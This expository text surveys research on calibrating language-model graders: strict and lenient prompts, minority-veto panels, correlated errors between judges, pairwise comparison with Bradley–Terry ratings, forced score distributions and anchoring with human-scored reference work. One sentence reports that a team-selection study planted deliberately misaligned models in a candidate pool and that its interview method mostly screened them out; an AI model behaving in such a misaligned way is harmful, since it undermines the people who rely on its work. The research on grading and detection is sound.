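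About 9% of the items in Ryu and colleagues' rubrics rewarded a model for leaving something out, which in this kind of training works like a penalty for including it. In another test, they had a language model increase the weights of these items and trained again with coverage alone. The answers stayed almost as long as before, and GPT-5.4 preferred them to the original model's only 8.5% of the time. Larger weights might have done more, but a negative criterion can only discourage a fault that someone thought to write down, and most padding is material that no item mentions.

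## Telling the grader to be strict, and letting a dissenting grader veto

Penalties and caps take time to write. Two quicker ways to lower scores are to add a few words to the prompt telling the grader to be harsh, and to ask several graders and reject the work if even a few of them object. Both produce more low scores, but often for work that doesn't deserve them.

### Lower scores, same order

In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton argues for telling the grader to be harsh. GPT-OSS-120B rated short explanations written by three other models and by itself on nine criteria, from 1 to 5, and its scores were very lenient. Overton then added three lines to the prompt, including "Act as an extremely harsh, but fair evaluator". The range of average coherence scores widened from 4.84–4.89 to 3.63–4.50, but average relevance scores stayed at the ceiling, at about 5.00. Overton had no human scores for comparison,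 so it is unclear whether the wider gaps reflect real differences in quality.

*Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did have human scores. Six models graded 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a strict one that told them to assume the work had flaws. On the essays, the average score fell from 3.35 to 2.73 out of 5, while the human average was 3.49. The root-mean-square error rose from 0.64 to 0.97, and the rank correlation barely changed, from 0.504 to 0.499. The summaries showed the same pattern. The strict prompt made graders that were already too harsh even harsher, without making them better at telling good work from bad.

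A lenient prompt reduced the error on both tasks because it raised scores that had been too low. A direct warning against compression, discussed below, did not improve any model.

### A strict preamble on two exams

In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) tested strictness on two practical computing exams at one university. The computer vision exam had 570 students and was worth 35 points, and the machine learning exam had 1,038 students and was worth about 65. Two people independently marked every student, and the average of their marks was the human reference score. Their marks differed by an average of 2.61 points on the computer vision exam and 5.13 on the machine learning exam.

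Seventeen open-weight models graded both exams with two versions of the prompt. The neutral version described the grader as "a strict but fair teaching assistant". The strict version replaced this with "You are a HARSH teaching assistant." It also required the "MINIMUM defensible score" for any task that was incomplete, buggy or off the rubric, and included the instruction "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." The graders could not run the code, so they had to guess whether it worked.

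Habibullah and colleagues count a model as usable if its error is within about three times the gap between the human markers, which puts the limit at a mean absolute error of 8 points on the first exam. All 17 models were within this limit with the neutral prompt, but 14 exceeded it with the strict preamble. Three gave almost no marks: Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B averaged 0.00 out of 35 and GLM-4-9B averaged 0.56, while the human average was about 26. Size gave little protection, and GLM-4.5-Air had an error of 21 points despite its 106 billion parameters. The two largest models, both from the Qwen family, did stay within the limit.

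### The sentences that withhold credit

To find out which words did the damage, Habibullah and colleagues first changed only the adjective. Mistral with a "FAIR" teaching assistant and the other two sentences intact still had an error of 25.05. With the neutral prompt and "harsh" as its only adjective, the error was 4.23, close to the 3.66 it had before. They then added the two credit-withholding sentences to the harsh opening one at a time, with these mean absolute errors on the first exam:

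| Model | Neutral prompt | Harsh opening only | Plus minimum score | Plus no partial credit | All three sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.49 | 9.37 | 15.55 | 12.92 | 20.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.66 | 5.62 | 10.33 | 26.04 | 26.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.31 | 8.46 | 23.45 | 26.04 | 26.04 |

A grader that gives everyone zero has an error of 26.04. The ban on partial credit alone caused this in two of the three models, while the demand for the minimum score hurt the Qwen model more. Preambles that asked for a "rigorous" or "exacting" grader but contained neither sentence each pushed only two of 13 models out of range.

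An instructor who wants a tougher grader can probably ask it to be rigorous, but shouldn't tell it to withhold credit. If code that fails to run should lose marks, the instructor can set how many by capping the score for that task.

### Three kinds of failure

Models with similar average errors behaved quite differently. Five of the 17 gave zeros across whole submissions. Another five gave many students zero on the first question but still awarded marks on the second. The remaining seven gave few zeros and marked students down more evenly, and three of these stayed within the usable range.

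Gemma-3-27B, for instance, gave nobody a zero on the first question and had an error of 11.55. GLM-4-32B had a smaller error, 9.66, but gave 273 of the 570 students a zero on that question. Anyone testing a strict prompt should therefore count the zeros as well as average the errors.

In the second group, the score sometimes contradicted the explanation next to it. Both human markers gave one student 12 out of 12 on the first question. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B listed credits totaling 10 points for the same answer, then gave it a 0. Habibullah and colleagues read the explanations from two models and found such contradictions in 20% and 43% of the zeros. A program that added up the listed credits would have caught them.

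The cause of these errors is still unclear. The score seems to have followed the ban on partial credit while the explanation followed the rubric. But removing the detailed points breakdown from the prompt, which should have reduced that conflict, made the errors larger in all five models tested.

### Why the preamble helped on the second exam

On the machine learning exam, the same preamble made ten models grade less accurately and seven more accurately. With the neutral prompt, 15 of the 17 had marked this exam too high, some by a lot.

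| Exam | Signed error, neutral | Signed error, strict | Absolute error, neutral | Absolute error, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision (35 points) | −2.7 | −14.9 | 4.5 | 14.9 |
| Machine learning (about 65 points) | +10.4 | −1.6 | 11.1 | 5.6 |

The preamble lowered this model's average by about 12 points on both exams. This roughly cancelled its over-marking on the second exam, but the model had not over-marked on the first. Excluding Llama-3.1-8B, which again gave everyone zero, the correlation between a model's signed error under the neutral prompt and the change in its absolute error was −0.73. The more a model had over-marked, the more the preamble tended to help.

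Subtracting ten points from every neutral score would have removed the same average generosity without the risk that the model stops grading. Showing this model two worked examples per question cut its error from 4.5 to 3.3 on the first exam and from 11.1 to 5.8 on the second, where it did almost as well as the preamble. A stronger model marked those examples, so this doesn't test human-scored ones, but adding examples is much safer than a change that helps on one exam and ruins the grading on the other.

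### Closed models

Closed models, which users can access only through a company's service, were less fragile. None left the usable range under the strict preamble, but the preamble raised their mean absolute error in every test on a full class.

| Model | Computer vision: neutral → strict | Machine learning: neutral → strict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 → 2.75 | 3.40 → 3.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 → 4.43 | 3.54 → 3.70 |
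| Claude Opus 5 | 3.54 → 5.17 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.69 → 6.90 | 4.30 → 5.11 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 3.34 → 5.75 | 7.53 → 9.02 |

On the first exam, all five had already marked too low. On the second, Flash-Lite had been 6.0 points too generous, and the preamble made it 7.8 points too harsh.

Lenient instructions were just as unpredictable. One lenient instruction cut GPT-5.4's error on the first exam from 4.69 to 2.69 but raised it on the second from 4.30 to 8.30.

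### Repair by light fine-tuning

Habibullah and colleagues tried two prompting fixes that kept the strict preamble. Grading each rubric row separately left three of four models out of range. Using a third call to reconcile a strict grade with a neutral one brought errors back only to roughly the neutral level and took three calls, so one might as well use the neutral prompt alone.

Fine-tuning a small set of extra weights for each of five small open models, using about 3,900 human-marked answers from both exams, worked much better. On students not included in the training, the average error fell from 5.54 to 1.87 on the first exam and from 7.95 to 3.41 on the second. Before training, the strict preamble raised Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's error on the first exam from 4.06 to 23.81. After training, the error was 1.89 without the preamble and 1.85 with it. Across all five fine-tuned models, three harsh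 wordings and both exams, harsh wording raised the error by at most 0.32 points.

The average of two markers is an easier target than either marker alone, so the researchers also compared each model with the markers individually. Suppose the markers give 24 and 28 and the model gives 27. The model is 3 points from one marker and 1 from the other, or 2 on average, while the markers are 4 apart. By this measure, the trained models agreed with the markers better than the markers agreed with each other in nine of ten combinations of model and exam, and about equally well in the tenth.

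The training also widened the spread of scores. On the first exam, Llama-3.1-8B's scores had a standard deviation of only 2.1 before training. The trained models' scores had standard deviations between 7.3 and 7.5, close to the 8.0 for human scores. However, a grader that ignores a strict preamble probably can't be made tougher by a legitimate one either, so an instructor who raises the standard may need to retrain it. Both exams also came from the same university.

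### Agreeable graders and the minority veto

If one grader is too lenient, adding a stricter one might balance it. Song and colleagues had a strict and a lenient grader discuss each essay, then averaged their final scores. Working alone, the strict grader averaged 2.73 and the lenient one 3.57, for a midpoint of 3.15. After discussion, their average was 2.90, which was further than the midpoint from the human average of 3.49. The strict grader had more influence than the lenient one, and a veto rule deliberately gives it that extra influence.

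Another paper called *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested vetoes on feedback for 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote comments on the programs, and the same 14 judged whether each comment was valid. People checked the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid.

Most graders accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. Overall accuracy hides it because most comments are valid. Among 1,000 comments, 925 are valid and 75 invalid, so a grader with exactly those rates judges 907 correctly, while a grader that accepts everything judges 925 correctly.

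Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least agreeable. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments, but also 16.2% of the valid ones. Out of every 1,000 comments, it rejected about 40 invalid ones and 150 valid ones.

Under a majority vote, the panel rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Under a minority veto, in which any four of the 14 graders could reject a comment, the panel rejected 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. Jain and colleagues used the human labels to help choose the threshold of four.

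The researchers mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's comments was valid. The largest error for any of the six models was 17.6 percentage points with a single grader, 4.8 with the majority vote and 2.8 with the veto. The last two figures were calculated after the researchers had repaired many unreadable verdicts. Before the repair, 9.7% of verdicts were missing, and the majority vote's largest error was 14.8 points because it required eight votes for "valid", so a missing verdict had the same effect as an objection. The veto counted only actual objections, so missing verdicts hardly affected it.

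The veto estimated the share of valid comments well, but almost two-thirds of its rejections were wrong. Per 1,000 comments, it rejected about 42 valid and 23 invalid ones, and accepted 52 invalid ones. The 42 wrong rejections nearly cancel the 52 wrong acceptances, so the estimated share of valid comments is 93.5%, close to the true 92.5%. This many wrong rejections is acceptable for comparing models but quite bad for deciding which comments a student should see.

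### Correcting the acceptance rate

Jain and colleagues got better estimates by modelling the bias directly. If g is the true share of valid comments, c the share of valid comments a grader accepts and m the share of invalid comments it accepts, then the share it accepts overall is

a = g·c + (1 − g)·m

and therefore g = (a − m)/(c − m). Suppose a grader accepts 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones, and it accepts 92% of a new model's comments. The true share of valid comments is then (0.92 − 0.75)/(0.96 − 0.75), or 81%. The division makes the result fragile, since a change of one point in the acceptance rate moves the estimate by almost five.

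To steady the regression, they fitted the rates of all 14 graders and the valid shares of all 14 models together, and penalised solutions that departed from the human labels. Without any labels, the error was 15.8 points. With one model's comments labelled, the method matched the best voting rule, and with five it was off by 1.2 points. The 1.2 is an average over tests on one model at a time, while the veto's 2.8 is the worst of six, so the comparison somewhat favours the regression. Still, with four or more labelled models, even the regression's worst result beat the best voting rule.

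The labels took about 200 hours of work for five models. The method also assumes that a grader is equally prone to agree with every model's comments, and it corrects only the overall share, so it can't identify which comments are invalid.

### The arithmetic of a veto

In the strictest kind of veto, a single objection is enough. If n independent graders each wrongly reject a share p of good work, at least one of them objects to a good piece with probability

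1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With five graders and p = 5%, this is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The same formula gives the benefit. If each grader rejects 25% of bad work, at least one of the five objects to a bad piece 76% of the time. The table shows what happens if the rule requires more objections.

| Objections needed, out of five | Good work rejected | Bad work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One | 22.6% | 76.3% |
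| Two | 2.3% | 36.7% |
| Three (majority) | 0.1% | 10.4% |

One such agreeable grader working alone would reject 25% of the bad work. A majority vote would reject even less, because each grader usually misses the fault.

Whether one objection should be enough to reject a piece depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. With 925 good and 75 bad pieces, lowering the requirement from two objections to one catches about 30 more bad pieces and rejects about 188 more good ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a bad piece is more than about six times as harmful as rejecting a good one.

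In *Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026), panels of one to six models judged 492 database queries and accepted a query only if every member called it correct. The rule suits this task because a wrong query can corrupt later decisions unnoticed, while a rejected one goes to a person for review. Small panels of strong models accepted fewer wrong queries and still passed many correct ones, though the results depended heavily on which models were on the panel.

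### Graders that make the same mistakes

Real graders aren't independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three language models repeated another grader's errors on medical answers 55.8% of the time, about twice the baseline rate of 27.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The number of independent graders that would carry the same information is

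n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

which is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. However many graders with this correlation one adds, the number never exceeds 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and when they were unanimous they were right only 90.9% of the time.

When a single objector can veto, correlation between graders' mistakes reduces both the harm and the benefit. If five graders made exactly the same mistakes, they would reject 5% of good work and 25% of bad work, just as one does. Jain and colleagues' data suggest that real panels do worse than they would if they fell evenly between this case and the independent one.

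All 14 graders missed the same 26% of the invalid comments. If they had been independent and each had missed 75%, they would all have missed the same comment only 1.8% of the time. They unanimously accepted about 58% of the valid comments, close to the 56% expected from independent graders with a 4% error rate. So the graders' misses overlapped heavily, but their false alarms accumulated almost as if the graders were independent. A veto by any one of the 14 would therefore have caught at most about 74% of the invalid comments and rejected up to 42% of the valid ones, though some of that 42% may be missing verdicts.

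*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) reports that a panel of seven models checking code wrongly rejected 33.7% of correct programs when one vote could decide the outcome, compared with 7.5% otherwise. When a panel is split, it is therefore better to ask a person than to fail the work.

### Severity comes first

Letting any grader veto a pass also makes a panel at least as strict as its harshest member. When grading the same set of items in the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5%, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7%. If any of the three could veto, at most 41.7% of the items could pass, whatever the quality of the work.

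Anyone adding a strict instruction or a veto should therefore first measure each grader's signed error in each quality band, using a neutral prompt and human-scored work from the same exam. Correlation with human scores can't replace this measurement, as Sunkavalli also found.

If a grader scores everything too high by about the same amount, subtracting a constant is safer than telling it to be strict. If its scores are compressed, strictness would push strong work down further. Unlike subtraction, a strict instruction might separate work that the grader has bunched at the top of the scale. It is worth trying there if it doesn't forbid partial credit, and worth keeping only if the scores rank the work more accurately and no unexplained zeros appear.

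A veto is defensible when accepting faulty work would do serious harm and a person reviews whatever the panel rejects. Each grader's rate of rejecting good work matters most, because every grader added to the panel is another chance of a false rejection. When the panel grades students, a human marker should review any objection before it lowers a mark.

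## Comparing pieces of work and forcing a spread of scores

Strict instructions lower a grader's scores but rarely help it rank the work more accurately. With comparison, the grader ranks the work first, and the scores are derived from the ranking. A grader that gives two essays an 8 can often still pick the worse one when it reads them side by side.

A grader needs a standard for what a 3 looks like to give an essay a 3, but it only needs to notice a difference between two essays to pick the worse one. Direct comparison can also separate essays that rounding would tie, such as two that the grader would put at 8.3 and 7.8. And a model that has learned to write "8" too often can't do so when the only possible answers are A and B.

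Ties are common when graders score work one piece at a time. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, Uehara (2026) had a DeepSeek model score the fluency of 130 English learners from transcripts. The model used only about six different scores, and 27% of learner pairs tied. Uehara also cites an essay-scoring study by Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in which pairwise comparison raised Llama-3.1-8B's QWK from 0.021 to 0.633. A QWK of 0.021 is barely better than chance, so most graders have much less to gain.

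A grader that misses a false claim when it scores one essay will probably still miss it when it compares two, and a grader that favours long answers will still favour them. Many models also favour either the first or the second piece in the prompt because of its position, so it's best to run each comparison twice with the order swapped.

### From comparisons to a ranking

Counting wins gives a rough ranking, but it is unfair if some essays faced stronger opponents than others. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this. It gives every piece of work a positive number s, its strength, and assumes that

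P(A beats B) = s_A ÷ (s_A + s_B)

Suppose several graders compare three essays, making 15 comparisons of each pair.

| Pair | Result | Predicted by strengths 4, 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 10 of 15 | 4/6 × 15 = 10 |
| B against C | B wins 10 of 15 | 2/3 × 15 = 10 |
| A against C | A wins 12 of 15 | 4/5 × 15 = 12 |

A program searches for the strengths that make the observed results most likely. At the best fit, every essay's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these example results perfectly, but real results usually fit only roughly.

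Leaderboards often convert strengths to a chess rating scale, where the gap between two ratings is 400 × log₁₀ of the ratio of the strengths. Doubling a strength therefore adds about 120 points. If the average rating is set at 1500, the three essays get 1620, 1500 and 1380.

Strengths of 40, 20 and 10 would predict the same results, because only the ratios matter. The comparisons therefore don't show whether the three essays are excellent or terrible. Turning a ranking into a score requires outside information about how good the work is.

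A rating gap also measures how reliably one essay beats another, not how much better it is. If A is only slightly better than B but the graders always notice, A wins every time and the formula pushes A's strength towards infinity. Programs usually prevent this with a small penalty on extreme strengths. So a wide spread of ratings is weak evidence of a wide spread of quality.

Forcing a choice between equally good essays adds noise, so some graders may also declare a tie. In Davidson's extension of the model, the probability of a tie is

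θ√(s_A·s_B) ÷ (s_A + s_B + θ√(s_A·s_B))

where θ controls how common ties are. With θ = 0.5, two equally strong essays tie 20% of the time. If one is 16 times as strong as the other, they tie about 11% of the time.

Scoring 30 essays separately takes 30 calls, while comparing every pair takes 435, or 870 if each pair is compared in both orders. Not every pair needs a comparison, as long as a chain of wins and losses connects all the essays.

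### Rubric scores and head-to-head results for the same work

In *Before the Action* (July 2026), Zhong, Jiang and colleagues used both methods on the same answers. In their benchmark, a model gets the facts of a case without the conclusion and has to propose hypotheses worth investigating. For example, if the facts are server errors and fragments of logs, a good answer might suggest a memory leak. The benchmark has 988 cases from three scientific fields and three analytical ones, such as accident investigation.

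The evaluation included answers from fifteen models and an anonymized reference set of hypotheses drawn from the original expert documents. A grading model, Seed-2.0-Pro, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on a rubric. It also compared answers in pairs, in both orders, with five possible verdicts from "much better" through a tie to "much worse".

In the scientific fields, 95–98% of the rubric scores were 4 or higher. In every field, the models' average rubric scores were within one point of each other. The head-to-head ratings spanned 345 to 490 points, depending on the field. Zhong and colleagues suggest that when a question has no single correct answer, a grader finds it easier to prefer one answer over another than to give a low score. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

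They also calculate that the rubric scores are 430 to 725 times more compressed than the ratings. That figure means little because the units differ, and multiplying every rating by ten would make the figure ten times as large. Agreement with other judges is better evidence that the ratings reflect real differences. Experts in three of the fields made 1,500 comparisons of their own, and their overall ranking had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the grader's.

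Agreement was much weaker in biomedicine. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.53 there and 0.97 in financial analysis. A second grading model agreed with the first on only 66% of individual comparisons, but the two models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.92.

Such noisy verdicts can give a stable ranking because each model answered hundreds of cases, so many mistakes averaged out. A student usually hands in one essay, and its rank depends on far fewer comparisons. Someone marking essays this way shouldn't expect a correlation of 0.92 from a handful of comparisons per essay.

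The rubric scores and the comparisons ranked the models somewhat differently. Kendall's τ between the two rankings ranged from 0.52 to 0.82 across the fields, which means that roughly 76% to 91% of pairs were in the same order in both. In a larger test in which each model answered in two ways, the expert-derived hypotheses ranked first of 31 entries by rubric score, with an average of 4.85, but eighth in the comparisons.

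Zhong and colleagues checked only the head-to-head ranking against the experts, so it isn't clear which ranking was more accurate. They use the head-to-head ranking as the main result and keep the rubric scores for diagnosis. A ranking can't show which criterion a model did badly on, or whether all the models were good.

### Rescoring a batch side by side

A grader can also read a whole batch at once and give each piece a score. *You're Hired* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, September 2026), a study of how to pick language models that work well as a team, did this after ordinary scoring failed. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, asked ten candidate models four questions each and rated them from 1 to 10.

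The interviewer already had strict instructions not to reward fluency or length by itself, and to reserve scores of 9–10 for technically flawless answers that caught subtleties. The interviewer still gave all ten candidates a 9 or a 9.5, though Cao and colleagues found the candidates' answers visibly different in quality.

They then showed the interviewer all ten transcripts together, labelled Candidate A, Candidate B and so on. In a new prompt, they told it to compare the candidates and that it "MUST differentiate" between answers that differed in correctness, depth or honesty about uncertainty. Two candidates could share a score only if their answers were indistinguishable. Before giving equal scores, the interviewer had to reread the transcripts and look for a concrete difference, such as a missed edge case.

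Asking for a concrete difference is more sensible than asking for lower scores, because the interviewer has to find something in the work to justify a gap in scores. The instruction also sets no quota, so if all ten candidates are equally good, they can all keep a 9.

A score from this method depends on the rest of the batch. A decent transcript looks better next to nine poor ones than next to nine excellent ones. A second group of 32 candidates didn't fit in one batch of ten, so Cao and colleagues shuffled them into new batches three times and averaged the scores, which reduces the effect of batch assignment but doesn't remove it.

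A last step broke any remaining ties. The interviewer ranked the tied candidates without allowing equal places, and the program spread their scores upwards by fractions of a point, keeping them below the next higher score. Breaking ties makes sense for a study that has to choose exactly four models, but a teacher has no such reason to give two equally good essays different marks.

Cao and colleagues didn't test the rescoring step separately, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. The teams that the full interview method chose from the group of ten beat the average random team in 9 of 12 tests, but those it chose from the group of 32 did so in only 6 of 12. The method was better at spotting bad candidates, and when the researchers planted deliberately misaligned models in the pool, it kept them off the team more often than any other method. The scores were therefore somewhat informative, though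 this may be due more to the interviews than to the rescoring.

### Quotas and ranks turned into scores

A forced distribution fixes in advance what share of the work must receive each score. The simplest version is a strict quota. For example, the grader ranks ten essays and must give the bottom two a 3 or less.

A more flexible version takes the shares from past scores. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, used it to predict how satisfied particular people would be with a chatbot's replies. Some people rarely give a 5 and others give it constantly, so one scale doesn't suit everyone. The program ranks the grader's raw scores for one person on one kind of task, then applies

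new score = F⁻¹((rank + 0.5) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of replies, the lowest rank is 0, and F⁻¹ is the score at a given position in the person's past scores, sorted from low to high.

Suppose 15% of a person's past scores were 2s, 20% were 3s, 40% were 4s and 25% were 5s. The grader ranks five new replies from worst to best, which puts them at positions 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The lowest 15% of past scores are 2s, so the reply at 0.1 gets a 2. The others get 3, 4, 4 and 5.

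The formula uses only the order of the grader's raw scores, so it doesn't matter whether they ran from 1 to 5 or from 4.6 to 4.9. However, whole-number scores produce many ties, and breaking them arbitrarily gives different final scores to replies the grader rated equally. The same calculation can also map a grader's scores onto human markers' scores for similar work.

Wang and colleagues compared the mapping with a simpler correction, which adds the same number to every raw score so that the average matches the person's past average. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on 20 users. The last column is F1, which is high only if the grader finds most of the unsatisfactory replies and raises few false alarms.

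| Method | QWK | F1 for unsatisfactory replies |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 0.071 | 0.046 |
| Summary of the user's past ratings | 0.281 | 0.351 |
| Summary, then constant shift | 0.339 | 0.393 |
| Summary, then rank mapping | 0.337 | 0.405 |

The mapping helped, but the constant shift helped almost as much, so most of the mapping's gain probably came from correcting the average rather than from reshaping the whole distribution. Telling the grader what the user had liked and disliked before helped far more than either.

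The mapping also assumes that the new replies are about as good as the old ones. If a better chatbot replaces the old one and its replies are ranked only among themselves, it will get the same spread of scores as the old one. To compare chatbots, Wang and colleagues instead pass each candidate's scores through a reference distribution, so one model can average higher than another.

### What a quota does to a small batch

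Suppose 20% of all essays are poor, and a grader must fail exactly two in every batch of ten. The quota is right on average. But the number of poor essays varies from batch to batch, and a random batch contains exactly two only 30% of the time:

10!/(2!·8!) × 0.2² × 0.8⁸ = 0.302

The next table assumes that the grader ranks every batch perfectly, so the quota causes all the mistakes.

| Poor essays in the batch | How often | Good essays failed | Poor essays passed |
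|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 26.8% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 30.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 20.1% | 0 | 1 |
| 4 or more | 12.1% | 0 | 2 or more |

On average, the quota wrongly fails 0.48 essays per batch, which is 24% of the essays it fails. It also passes 24% of the poor essays. Larger batches reduce both errors. With random batches of 100 and a quota of 20, about 8% of the failures are wrong, and with batches of 1,000 and a quota of 200, about 2.5% are.

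A larger batch helps only if it is a fair sample of all the work. If all ten essays in a batch deserve an 8 or a 9, the grader must still fail two of them to meet the quota. If five deserve an 8, the choice of which two to fail is arbitrary. In a weak batch, a quota for top scores forces the grader to give them to the least bad essays.

Quotas also hide progress. If last year's essays deserved an average of 5 and this year's deserve 7, a fixed distribution gives both years the same average. A student who improves as much as everyone else keeps the same rank and score. A school could not use these scores to tell whether its new writing course worked.

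### Forced ranking of employees

Many companies have ranked their staff this way, and some dismissed the people at the bottom, a practice known as "rank and yank". In *Tournament-Based Performance Evaluation and Systematic Misallocation*, McEntire (2025) simulated a company with 994 engineers in 142 teams of seven. Each manager knew exactly how talented every team member was and had to mark the weakest for dismissal.

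With random teams, 45 of the 142 labelled engineers, or 32%, weren't among the weakest 15% of the company. This matches the chance that a team of seven contains nobody from the bottom 15%, which is 0.85⁷, or 32%. In such a team, the label must be wrong.

When McEntire then made the teams differ in quality, as if good managers attracted good engineers, the share of wrong labels rose to 53%. A school would face the same problem if it applied the same quota separately to an advanced class and a remedial one.

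McEntire overstates the results by describing them as equivalent to random allocation. A lottery would pick someone from the bottom 15% only 15% of the time, while the managers did so 68% of the time with random teams and 46% with unequal ones. Some of the wrongly labelled engineers were probably just above the 15% cutoff. But real managers don't know everyone's exact talent, so their errors could be worse.

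Scullen, Bergey and Aiman-Smith (2005) ran an earlier simulation with more favourable results. They modelled companies that dismissed their lowest-rated workers and hired replacements every year for 30 years. They varied how many workers the companies dismissed, how many left by choice, how reliable the ratings were and how well the companies chose new staff. According to Newswise, the workforce's potential improved in every scenario, by up to 48% when ratings were reliable and dismissals frequent. Average gains were about 16% a year for the first two years, 2% in year six and nothing after year 20.

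These gains came from replacing people, and a grader can't replace a weak essay with a better one. But the simulation shows that a forced ranking can be informative when the ratings behind it are reliable. It also shows that the ranking becomes less useful as the group improves, even though the quota still requires the same number of dismissals.

Neither simulation measured how people react. McEntire cites Chen and colleagues' (2025) study of a global pharmaceutical company, in which high performers whose ratings were lowered to fit the distribution left at rates 34% to 206% higher than colleagues with accurate ratings. McEntire also cites experimental evidence that forced distributions reduce knowledge sharing within teams. Students who compete for a fixed number of good marks have a similar reason not to help each other.

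A gentler rule might keep some of the benefit. *A new hope for rank and yank* reports that, in simulations, putting low-ranked workers on probation before any dismissal preserved some of the gains. It might also seem fairer. In grading, a low rank could send an essay to a human marker without lowering its score.

### The Wellesley grade ceiling

In 2004 Wellesley College adopted a rule that average grades in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students "should not exceed a 3.33, or a B+", according to Kristy Ju in *The Key Reporter*. Professors could still choose the mix of grades, but in a course at the limit, each extra A (4.0) needs about two Bs (3.0) to balance it, because an A is 0.67 points above the average and a B is 0.33 below it.

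The limit mattered mostly in the humanities and social sciences, because the sciences and economics already graded lower. To study the policy's effect, Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014), in *The Effects of an Anti-grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, compared grade changes in the departments that had to lower grades with those in the departments that didn't. A trend that affected the whole college would show up in both groups, so it wouldn't count as an effect of the policy.

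Rathod reported in the student newspaper article *Humanities, most social sciences grades fell by a sixth of a letter* that grades in the affected departments fell by about that amount. Professors complied by compressing grades less at the top. The gap between science and humanities grades also narrowed considerably, according to Quartz's *What happens when an elite American university kills grade inflation*, so the ceiling made grades from different departments easier to compare.

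Butcher and colleagues found that the rule also reduced enrolments and majors in the affected departments, lowered students' ratings of professors there, and widened racial gaps in grades. Some professors objected that the rule interfered with academic freedom and the norms of their fields, according to Wellesley Magazine's *Anti-grade-inflation policies come of age*.

The study shows that a ceiling can lower grades and spread them out, but it can't show whether the new grades were more accurate, because nobody regraded the work independently.

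*Grade inflation evidence from two policies* (Conversable Economist, 2014) describes how Cornell University instead published information about average grades in its courses, so that readers could see how generous a grade was. An automated grader could similarly report an essay's rank in the class alongside its score. Readers could then see, for example, that an 8 was the lowest score in the class, without the grader lowering any scores.

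### When a forced distribution is worth its cost

Supporters of forced distributions usually argue that people avoid unpleasant judgements. Without a quota, managers drift towards rating everyone highly, and a company can't compare ratings from different departments. A quota makes managers look for differences between employees. McEntire sets out this argument before attacking it.

Much of this applies to automated graders. A forced distribution removes differences in severity between graders, because a harsh grader and a lenient one that rank the work in the same order will give identical final scores. It also removes compression, as long as the raw scores aren't tied. If they are, the grader has to compare the tied essays first.

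Quotas also suit decisions with a fixed number of places. A scholarship committee that can fund 20 of 400 applicants has to turn down 380, however good the applications are. A teacher with time to reread only five essays can pick the five weakest without believing they are bad. Only the ranking matters in these cases. Training methods that compare each answer with others in its group also need only relative quality.

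When a score is meant to show a student how good an essay is, a forced distribution is defensible only if the batch is large and its quality is stable, as in a national exam with similar candidates every year. A class of 30 is too small, and answers from one language model are rarely a representative sample.

### Mixing in work that already has a score

Comparing essays shows which are better, but not what score each deserves. A small reference set of work that people have already scored can set the level. The grader compares the new essays with each other and with the reference set, which is the same in every batch. The grader doesn't see the reference scores, because they could anchor its judgments.

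Suppose the three essays have ratings of 1620, 1500 and 1380, and two reference essays have human scores of 3 and 7. In one class, the comparisons give the reference essays ratings of 1400 and 1600. The 200 rating points between them correspond to four score points, so each rating point equals 0.02 score points. Essay A, at 1620, is 20 rating points above the reference essay with a 7, so it gets 7 + 20 × 0.02 = 7.4.

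In a second class, the three essays differ from one another by the same amounts, but they do better against the reference essays, which end up at 1300 and 1500.

| Essay | Rating in both classes | Score in first class | Score in second class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1620 | 7.4 | 9.4 |
| B | 1500 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| C | 1380 | 2.6 | 4.6 |

The second class scores two points higher than the first when both are graded against the reference essays, but the two would look the same without them. If every essay in a batch were better than the reference essay that scored 7, none would have to get a low score, and any improvement from one year to the next would be visible in the scores.

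Two reference essays are too few in practice, because a harsh marker on one of them shifts every new score. Even with five, if each human score has a random error of about one point, the error in their average is about 0.45 points, and it affects the whole batch. The straight line between rating and score is also only an approximation, and it is least reliable beyond the highest and lowest reference essays. The set should therefore include both very poor and excellent work, preferably scored by several markers.

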